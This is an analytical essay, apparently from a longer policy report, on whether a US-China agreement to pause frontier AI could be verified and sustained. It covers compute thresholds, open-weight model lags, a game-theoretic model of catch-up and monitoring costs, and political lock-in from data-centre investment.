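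### Shrinking clusters

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also ban anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Inspection gets harder as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with smaller clusters. According to the proposal, which cites Ho and colleagues (2024), the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen threefold each year. At that rate, the smallest cluster that inspectors must be able to find would be 27 times smaller after three years.

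If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about two years at the 16-chip limit, which is probably too slow to worry anyone. Three years later, the same capability would take only 3.7 × 10²² operations, which 16 chips could complete in 27 days. The limit would have to fall to 0.6 of a chip to give the original level of protection. The thresholds for training runs have the same problem. After about 4.2 years, a run that matched the weakest of today's banned runs would need fewer than 10²² operations and no approval. The parties could lower the thresholds, but they would then be inspecting increasingly ordinary computers.

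The conclusion survives a fair amount of error in the threefold rate, since the cluster would be 8 times smaller after three years at a twofold rate and 64 times smaller at a fourfold rate. The gap between the United States and China gives a crude check on the rate. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports an estimate that China, with roughly a sixteenth of American computing power, should be about 13 months behind on that basis alone. For a sixteenfold shortfall to equal a 13-month lag, the frontier's effective compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) has to grow about 13-fold a year. The world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so algorithms would have to account for the remaining factor of nearly 4. This only weakly supports the threefold rate,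 because the 13-month estimate may already assume some rate of algorithmic progress.

Individual models show much bigger jumps. In data that the research organisation Epoch AI published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and an updated DeepSeek-R1, from May 2025, both score about 142 on Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch estimates that training them took 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations respectively, an eightfold difference within three months. Algorithms don't generally improve that fast, and DeepSeek had the advantage of coming second. But a treaty has to account for developers who come second, and the compute they need can fall faster than the average trend suggests.

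Scher and colleagues conclude from this that a treaty has to restrict research on algorithms as well as count chips. They think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. If so, verification depends partly on how many skilled researchers there are and how many countries they live in.

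### How long a capability stays with the leaders

Limits on training do nothing about a dangerous model once its weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publication is permanent, because anyone can copy the model, strip out its safeguards and run it on private machines. The delay between the best closed models and comparable open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of how long governments have to act on a new capability.

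Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of that delay, and AISI has made its own.

| Published | Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability, Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| December 2025 | General capability, external data reported by AISI | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | General capability, Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Summer 2026 | Cyber capability, AISI | 4 to 7 months |
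| October 2026 | Cyber capability, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not establish a trend. AISI found that the gap on cyber had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025, while Epoch's estimate of the gap in general capability rose slightly. The two organisations use different tests, and AISI treats its results on simulated networks, where the gap was larger, as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks. It also warns that its findings cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

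The frontier moves quickly, so a lag of a few months can still mean a big difference in ability. The Decoder reported that when the British and American institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, it beat every earlier open-weight model but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. Older capabilities can also do harm. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

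Open-weight models took about five months to catch up with the frontier of early 2026. Diplomacy has been no faster, as the US-China dialogue confirmed in May still had no announced date in October.

The leading states and firms can slow the spread of frontier AI, though they haven't shown that they can stop it. According to 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the American ones rather than 13, mainly because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Chinese firms also rent American chips in data centres abroad, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter American rules on these rentals, together with better defences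 against distillation, could widen the lag to as much as nine months.

### The case that two states are still enough

Computing power is getting more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures, puts the American share of each year's new supply at 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they are less powerful.

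These are estimates from customs records. The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Smuggling makes the estimates less certain, and Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total compute. A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it, because Chinese firms rent so much compute abroad. An older Epoch measure, which covered only large clusters, put China's share at 15% in May 2025.

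By any of these estimates, the United States and China together hold more than 80% of the world's AI compute. They also account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch's database. Five American companies held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Few other states could train a frontier model soon, and those that could would need chips from a supply chain that Washington already influences heavily.

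This is a good argument for starting with two states, and MIRI's researchers more or less accept it. They want an executive council that begins with just the United States and China. But they expect a bilateral deal without global enforcement to last only until the next-closest developer catches up, probably within a couple of years. They also argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which weakens any argument based on shares. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for AI research, puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If 18% of that is outside the two countries, they would have about 3 million H100-equivalents beyond their borders, and a frontier training run takes thousands. Some of those chips belong to American cloud companies that Washington can regulate, but plenty of others would remain.

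Both governments also have to believe that capability is concentrated. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that the obstacle is mainly psychological. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind for a year, yet people in the debate keep describing China as catching up, citing its electricity, engineers or data. China does generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the chips China lacks. If Qian is right, fear of diffusion can block a deal even while capability is still concentrated.

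Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, is more optimistic. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, he argues that wider access would help because states with something at stake will want rules. Many middle powers want a say in the standards that shape their societies but cannot afford to build rival frontier models. He thinks they would gain leverage and a legitimate role in verification if they pooled their researchers and computing budgets. Several already cooperate through the network of AI safety institutes.

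A pooled programme strong enough to give middle powers leverage might also be able to train frontier models, which would add another party that has to comply, so pooling is not a clear gain. The argument is stronger for giving middle powers access to finished systems and inspections than for giving them the ability to build frontier models. A state that uses AI heavily but cannot train it has a lot to lose from accidents and little to give up by supporting a limit (in Barrett's terms, its c is small).

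### When two signatures would stop being enough

National shares of compute are a poor warning sign because they could stay lopsided while dangerous capabilities spread to more states and firms. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will hold about 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe about 5%, and the rest of the world outside the United States about 11%. That leaves the United States and China with roughly 84%, about what they have now. Over the same five years, a threefold annual improvement in algorithms would shrink the cluster needed for a given capability by a factor of 243.

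A more telling sign would be a developer outside both countries training a model less than a year behind the frontier, on hardware it controlled and without distilling another developer's model. A treaty would then need a third government's consent from the start. The other sign would be a developer in any country matching the best models of 2026 for $500,000, the price of 16 H100s in 2025.

Open-weight models will provide an earlier test. If the lag Epoch measured in October holds, one of them should match Mythos Preview's cyber abilities by about the end of 2026. No agreement could then keep those abilities among a few companies, and governments could negotiate only over more advanced ones. If no open-weight model has matched them by the middle of 2027, the leading developers are keeping their most dangerous capabilities to themselves for longer than they used to, and a deal between two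 states would have more time to work.

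## Does growing compute shorten the life of an agreement?

Even if frontier AI stops spreading and a pause requires only the United States and China to agree, their agreement could still break down over time. Both would keep adding chips, and the later a country cheats, the faster it catches up. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long such an agreement could last.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

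In Gan's model, the leader is six months ahead when both countries stop work on more capable systems. Until then the follower has advanced through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Now suppose the follower secretly resumes while the leader keeps its word. Let a be the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, G₀ the gap in capability when the leader stops, and δ (delta) the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower draws level after

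T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment the leader stops. If δ, the monthly rate of diffusion, is 0.132 and u is 3.9, the follower catches up after T* = ln(4.9)/0.132, or 12 months. That is twice the six-month lead, because the follower had been getting 80% of its progress (3.9/4.9) from the leader and has less and less to copy once the leader stops.

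Nobody has measured δ or u, so Gan works backwards from two estimates in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. It estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. For both estimates to be true, diffusion would have to supply 94% of China's progress if the lead is four months, or 58% if it is eight.

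The simple formula treats a as constant, but in the full model the follower's own research speeds up. In that model, compute doubles every six months, close to the seven-month doubling time Emberson gives for the world's AI capacity. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research doubles in speed every year. With Gan's final values (δ = 0.106 and u = 4.4), a single catch-up takes almost 16 months under the simple formula but 12 in the full model.

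If a follower waits one year before cheating, its own research starts out twice as fast, and if it waits two years, four times as fast. The capability gap is the same, but the time to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. It falls more slowly than compute grows because diffusion, which accounts for most of the follower's early progress, does not depend on the follower's chips.

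### The price of deterrence

A shorter catch-up time leaves the leader a shorter response window, and that makes cheating harder to deter. The payoffs are again 2.5 each for pausing together, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, 1.0 each for racing and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. Suppose monitoring turns up evidence of a breakout m times a month on average. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival restarts, and otherwise it gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

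3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, so m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. With a window of 12 months, the minimum is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Each country must also gain enough from a pause to consent to monitoring. Gan assumes that each unit of m lowers each country's payoff by 27. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race (2.5 − 1.0), so neither country will consent to more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Deterrence needs at least 0.383/w, so the agreement can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which is called the critical window.

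| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout in month 24, but the pause would then be worth 0.70 to each country, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

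A treaty that permanently sets its deadline for detecting a breakout at the start will therefore fail later. If inspectors have ten months to find a breakout, they will catch one that begins with the pause, because the follower needs 12 months to overtake the leader. A breakout that begins a year later succeeds in 8.61 months, so inspectors who take the full ten months will report it after the follower has overtaken.

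### What moves the date

Gan varies the inputs one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
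| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress instead of 81% | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

Doubling the cost of monitoring doubles the critical window to 13.79 months, which is more than the follower needs even on the first day. Halving the cost cuts the window to 3.45 months, and the pause then holds until month 31.8. By that point, too little of the planned 36 months remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule.

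Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under a pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises each country's payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

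Similar rivals have less time to respond. A follower that relies on the leader slows down as it gets closer, but one that relies on its own research does not. If this second kind of follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. An agreement between two such countries could begin only if monitoring were cheaper than in the example.

The follower in Gan's baseline does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, but 80,000 Hours reports that China has roughly a sixteenth of American computing power, or about 6%. Since research speed goes up with the square root of compute, China's own research would run at a quarter of the American speed. That is close to the 0.27 in the case where diffusion supplies 61% of progress, and the pause would last 8 to 10 months instead of 18.9. The calculation assumes that China devotes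 the same share of its chips to research as the United States does and uses them equally well. Nobody outside the companies knows whether either assumption is true, but 18.9 months looks too long.

If the two countries are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Gan then asks how large a lead must be to decide the race. A pause between equally capable countries holds until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it cannot start if six months' worth is enough.

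Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result about similar rivals. Their one-shot game leaves out detection and covers only whether each state wants to pause when the other does. If the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, their formulas imply that two equally matched states can both keep a pause once they think losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A state far behind needs a ratio of up to 4.2, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. The two results are compatible, since similar rivals may be more willing to pause and less able to catch each other cheating.

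### How much rests on the payoffs

In the simulation, a follower that overtakes the paused leader does not necessarily win, although Gan treats it as having won. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower passes the frozen frontier but then has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. A breakout therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it against the leader before either has finished. If only finishing first counts, the follower gains much less than 3.2 by cheating, and the clock matters much less.

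The payoffs are also sensitive to the assumed danger of racing alone, which Gan sets at a 20% chance of catastrophe. At 30%, an unanswered breakout is worth 2.7 instead of 3.2, and the critical window shrinks from 6.89 months to about 2.3. The follower's catch-up time never gets that short during a three-year pause. At 34%, a breakout is worth 2.5, the same as keeping the pause, so deterrence is no longer needed. Above that, the game is the trust dilemma that *The Manhattan Trap* and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describe. A disagreement over whether the risk is 20% or 34% therefore affects the agreement's life more than most of the physical inputs do.

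A trust dilemma can still end in a race. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that verification does not change the payoffs, so each country would still resume if the other did. In Gan's game, too, mutual racing remains a stable outcome even after both countries accept monitoring. The model shows that cooperation can hold, but it does not estimate how likely governments are to choose it.

Greater danger can also weaken an agreement. Deterrence works only if the country that discovers a breakout would really restart, which means joining a race that may end in catastrophe. With the payoffs above, it would restart, because racing gives 1.0 and waiting gives 0.6. Gan also tries the risks from the underlying scenario, which are 80% for a race from the start of the pause and 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat is not credible and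 no monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable. On these figures, cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

The model's standard of deterrence may also be too low for real governments. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheats has a 68% chance of escaping detection until it is too late. The 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds exactly as the model assumes. But a government that wanted an even chance of catching a first-day breakout in time would have to spend 27 × ln(2)/12, or 1.56, on monitoring, which is more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. A 90% chance would cost 5.2. Cheaper monitoring would solve this, and the cost of 27 is an assumption, but that figure covers only resources, and inspections can also expose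 military secrets.

Gan acknowledges most of these limits. The game does not include false alarms or renegotiation. It also treats each review date as a separate decision, so neither country prepares for a collapse that both can see coming. A real government that expected the agreement to fail in month 19 would probably start preparing long before then. But countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by cheating.

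### Would a freeze on chips stop the clock?

If growing compute causes the problem, an agreement could limit compute as well as research. In the model that would work, because with a fixed stock of chips the follower's own research would be no faster in the second year than in the first, and its catch-up time would stop falling.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a way to compare agreements by how much defecting first would improve a state's chance of winning the race. It notes that an agreement based on verification can look unstable because a state could defect suddenly. Every month of chip-building during a pause makes this problem worse. The AI Futures Project compares compute that companies are barred from using for research to dry tinder, because it could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. In response, it has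 proposed a mechanism called mutually assured compute destruction.

Freezing chips is expensive because the same chips serve paying customers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the same institute as the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, describes a harsher last resort: states could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. That would also end the income from existing systems.

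A freeze would not stop algorithms from improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculates what fraction of a catalogue of past innovations needed less compute than various caps would allow. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the effect is the same as doubling a fixed stock of chips every 7.6 months, not much slower than the growth Gan assumes. The comparison is rough, because a threefold saving in training does not necessarily make research three times as productive. But Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some restrictions on research.

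Algorithmic progress also gives less warning than growth in chips. Governments can see data centres being built and respond by shortening the pause or tightening inspections. Scher and colleagues say steady algorithmic progress would also give plenty of notice that an agreement was becoming unstable, but they worry more about sudden jumps.

### Does the clock favour signing early?

Gan's model measures time from the start of the pause, so a pause that began in 2030 would last as long as one that began in 2027 if the lead, the balance of chips and the payoffs were the same in both years. The result is about how long a pause can last, and using it to argue for acting quickly requires further assumptions.

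Racing also shortens the response window, but slowly. While both countries race at full speed, the follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, compared with 7.1 months after an 18-month pause. Two countries that raced first and paused later would still start the pause above the critical window of 6.89 months. On these numbers, delaying a pause shortens the leader's response time by at most about two months, while an 18-month pause shortens it by almost five.

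An early pause may also end before the danger is greatest. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. An early pause still helps, because a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. But the best time to pause depends on how fast AI is progressing. A leader that pauses alone does best to start on the first day if the transition takes 18 months, and in month 14.8 if it takes 36. The AI Futures Project's team disagrees about whether slowing aggressively today would be clearly good or roughly neutral, but agrees that it would be good once AI can fully automate coding. Their median forecasts for that fall between 2027 and 2030.

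Even a short agreement could be worth having. In the simulation, a 12-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, while extending the pause from three years to four only lowers it from 2.3% to 1.5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes while the pause can still hold. But if the danger continues after the first country finishes, and the follower also carries on to the end, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

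Delay does more harm if China closes part of the gap in chips in the meantime, because the pause would then start with a shorter window and might not be able to start at all. Barnett adds other changes that would be hard to undo, and rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He also thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, so he advises governments to act before the evidence is clear.

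Waiting could also help if it made monitoring cheaper or cooperation more valuable. Barnett says that methods for telling what a chip is doing are still prototypes and cannot yet withstand an attack by a state. Halving the cost of monitoring would add 13 months to the life of Gan's agreement. Governments might also come to fear the race more, and so value a pause more. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

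Most of what Barnett wants done now is preparation. Governments would track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, fund monitoring research and exchange information with rivals. None of this requires anyone to stop developing AI. In Gan's model, it would make deterrence easier before a pause begins. The model supports early preparation much more strongly than an early pause. The AI Futures Project's Plan A separates preparation from the pause, with countries signing in 2029 and the pause starting six years later. But that pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as the one in Gan's main example can hold.

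## Does sunk investment create interests that will block an agreement?

A freeze on chips would stop the window for cooperation from closing in Gan's model, but the chips' owners would lose money. How much they lost would depend on whether the limit came before or after they had invested.

Suppose a data centre costs 10 to build, lasts five years, earns 3.5 a year and costs 1 a year to run. Over its life it brings in 5 × (3.5 − 1) = 12.5, which leaves a profit of 2.5 after the cost of construction. A ban before construction costs the owner that 2.5. If the government closes the data centre on the day it opens, the owner loses 12.5, five times as much, because the 10 spent on construction is a sunk cost, meaning the owner cannot recover it.

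Here, a finished data centre is worth five times as much as the plan for one, because the building work is over and all the income is still to come. An owner who holds on to it is therefore not committing the sunk cost fallacy.

The owner has less to lose from closure each year. After three years only two years of income remain, so closure costs 5. If the industry builds the same amount every year, the total that owners would lose from closure stays constant. If construction doubles every year, the total doubles too, and the newest data centres account for 62% of it. If construction then stopped, the total would fall by almost half in two years and by almost 90% in four. This kind of lock-in therefore grows quickly during a boom and fades within a few years after it ends, whereas power stations can lock in carbon emissions for decades.

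### The money at stake

Four companies account for much of the spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their latest forecasts for capital spending in 2026: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta, or $720–740 billion in all. In the third quarter they spent 84% more than a year earlier, close to the doubling in the example. If the example's proportions held for the whole sum, closure would cost the owners about $900 billion, compared with about $180 billion if they had not yet built anything. These estimates are rough because some of the money pays for things other than AI and nobody knows how profitable the rest will be.

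Spending will probably rise again in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion. SpaceX, which is expanding its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to increase its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

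The companies can no longer pay for all this spending out of their own income. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but in the same quarter of 2026 they were $45.2 billion short. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Lenders and new shareholders would therefore bear some of the losses from a closure, so they have a reason to oppose it.

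The wider American economy and stock market are also exposed to AI. AI investment drives a quarter of American economic growth, according to 24 Chasa's *Как кризата в Nvidia разклати Уолстрийт и заплаши да повлече световната икономика* (2026), citing a CNN analysis. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta make up 25% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. That figure overstates the market's dependence on AI, since most of these companies also have large older businesses.

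Share prices can fall long before any government closes a data centre. On 5 November, two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the S&P 500 lost 4.36%, or about $3 trillion. IBTimes UK's *Cathie Wood Says AI Slowdown Could Strengthen the Boom* attributes the fall to fears that closer scrutiny would slow data-centre construction. No law had changed, and the new Congress would not sit until January. The loss was about four times what the four companies will spend in 2026.

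The worked example understates this kind of loss. If investors expect the planned data centre to earn a profit of 2.5, the price they pay for the company's shares includes that profit. A ban before construction saves the cost of building, but these shareholders still lose what they paid for the expected profit.

### From investors to constituencies

Social scientists call it path dependence when early choices, including accidental ones, narrow later ones. The economist W. Brian Arthur published a standard model of it in 1989. People arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. For example, someone who prefers B might get 10 from it and 8 from A, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the technology they choose. If chance puts A more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A. From then on everyone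 chooses A, even if B would have been better in the long run.

Paul Pierson, a political scientist, argued in 2000 that politics is even more prone to lock-in than markets are. Groups that benefit from a policy gain money and organisation they can use to defend it. Bad policies face no pressure comparable to the competition that can drive out bad products. Politicians also tend to care more about the next election than about long-term consequences.

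AI has many potential beneficiaries of this kind. Chipmakers and power companies sell to data centres, construction workers build them, local governments can tax them, and savers own shares in the companies behind them. All of these groups can oppose closure without having an opinion on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

Some of the industry's money already goes into elections. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to a group on the other side. The industry is divided, but on these figures the opponents of strict rules started with at least five times as much money.

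### How the stakes reach the White House

Trump argues against limiting AI by pointing to the prosperity it brings. On the day of the November sell-off, he wrote that only "foolish leadership" would turn down such riches, and he blamed the fall on the election result, according to The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*. Two weeks later, in the Shenzhen speech in which he rejected global regulation, he claimed $25 trillion in new wealth for the United States under his administration, although he did not attribute all of it to AI, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

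Trump's treatment of Nvidia is better evidence than his speeches of how he would respond to a treaty limiting AI. Nvidia's shares fell 28% after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Trump then helped to arrange Huang's return, which 24 Chasa links to alarm about the stock market. A president who will take that political risk to support one company's share price would probably resist a treaty that threatened the whole sector.

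But Trump also has a reason to resist limits that is unrelated to sunk investment. In September, two days after several company heads asked for a slowdown, he said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Someone who sees AI as a race against China would reject a one-sided limit even if nobody had built any data centres. His remarks don't show how much each motive matters.

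Washington has also imposed costs on the industry during a market slump. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, the November chip rule requires data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before giving Chinese customers access to advanced chips. On 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details, so the guardrails could cost the companies nothing. The chip rule does cost them something, but most of the burden falls on sales to China and on operators abroad, and closing data centres in Texas would be much harder.

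### Rules that leave data centres running

Sunk investment matters most for limits that make a finished data centre worthless. Suppose a cap on training still lets the owner sell access to existing AI models, but cuts income from 3.5 to 2.8 a year for five years. The owner of a finished data centre loses 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. If the data centre is only planned, its income after running costs would be 5 × 1.8 = 9, less than the 10 it costs to build, so the owner cancels and loses the expected profit of 2.5. If the limit is instead a safety-testing rule that adds 0.1 a year to running costs, the owner loses 0.5 whether the data centre is finished or only planned, because the planned one is still worth building.

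| Rule | Cost to the owner before construction | Cost just after construction |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Training cap that cuts income to 2.8 a year | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Testing that adds 0.1 a year to running costs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a rule costs the owner less than 0.5 a year, a new data centre is still worth building, so the rule costs the owner the same whether it is adopted before or after construction. The growth of sunk investment is therefore no reason to hurry to adopt such rules. It is a strong reason to hurry only if the aim is an agreement that would switch the chips off, like Barnett's last resort.

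The effect of caps on training is hard to assess because no good public figure shows how much of the industry's value depends on future models. The income figure of 2.8 in the example is an assumption. A cap would save companies the cost of training new models, but it would also stop them from staying ahead of cheaper competitors. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by three to seven months. If a cap froze the frontier but didn't bind open-weight developers, they could catch up within a year, and prices would fall even though every data centre stayed open. A cap that also bound them would protect more of the leaders' income. Either way, investors who paid for rapid growth would lose money, and the November sell-off suggests they would react before the cap took effect.

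### Voters who want fewer data centres

Data centres also create opponents. Democrats who won in Nevada, Texas and Ohio made opposition to new data centres and promises of closer AI regulation central to their campaigns, according to The Daily Beast. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, says work on data centres must stop until the state has rules to protect residents, in remarks quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Trump acuză democrații pentru prăbușirea burselor*. KJZZ reports that voters in both parties opposed unlimited growth. Trump's reply to local communities was "Make them pay your community, but take advantage".

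This is compatible with Pierson's theory, since people who live with the noise and pollution may organise as readily as those who profit. Early evidence from the 2026 elections suggests that the industry's money wasn't decisive, at least in those three states.

These voters could slow the growth of compute, but few of them are asking for a treaty. A state that gets better terms from a developer may well let the data centre go ahead. In a September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten considered human control of AI an important priority for government. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026), which reports the survey, points out that such answers do not show which rules people would support.

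If only American construction slowed, an agreement with China could become harder, because in Gan's model a pause gets shorter as the follower's compute approaches the leader's. Slower building in Texas would help only if China also built more slowly. Developers might also move abroad. Trump has threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres in other countries, although his stated worry is that China would take them over (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*, 2026).

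### Companies that ask to be slowed down

Sunk investment does not simply turn companies against limits, since the heads of the largest AI developers are asking for them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worth the cost. He said his company would need the government's help with international coordination (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also called for a slowdown.

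Companies that fear each other can be in the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as rival countries, so a common rule can benefit them all. Amodei similarly argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a short delay by one can use up much of its lead.

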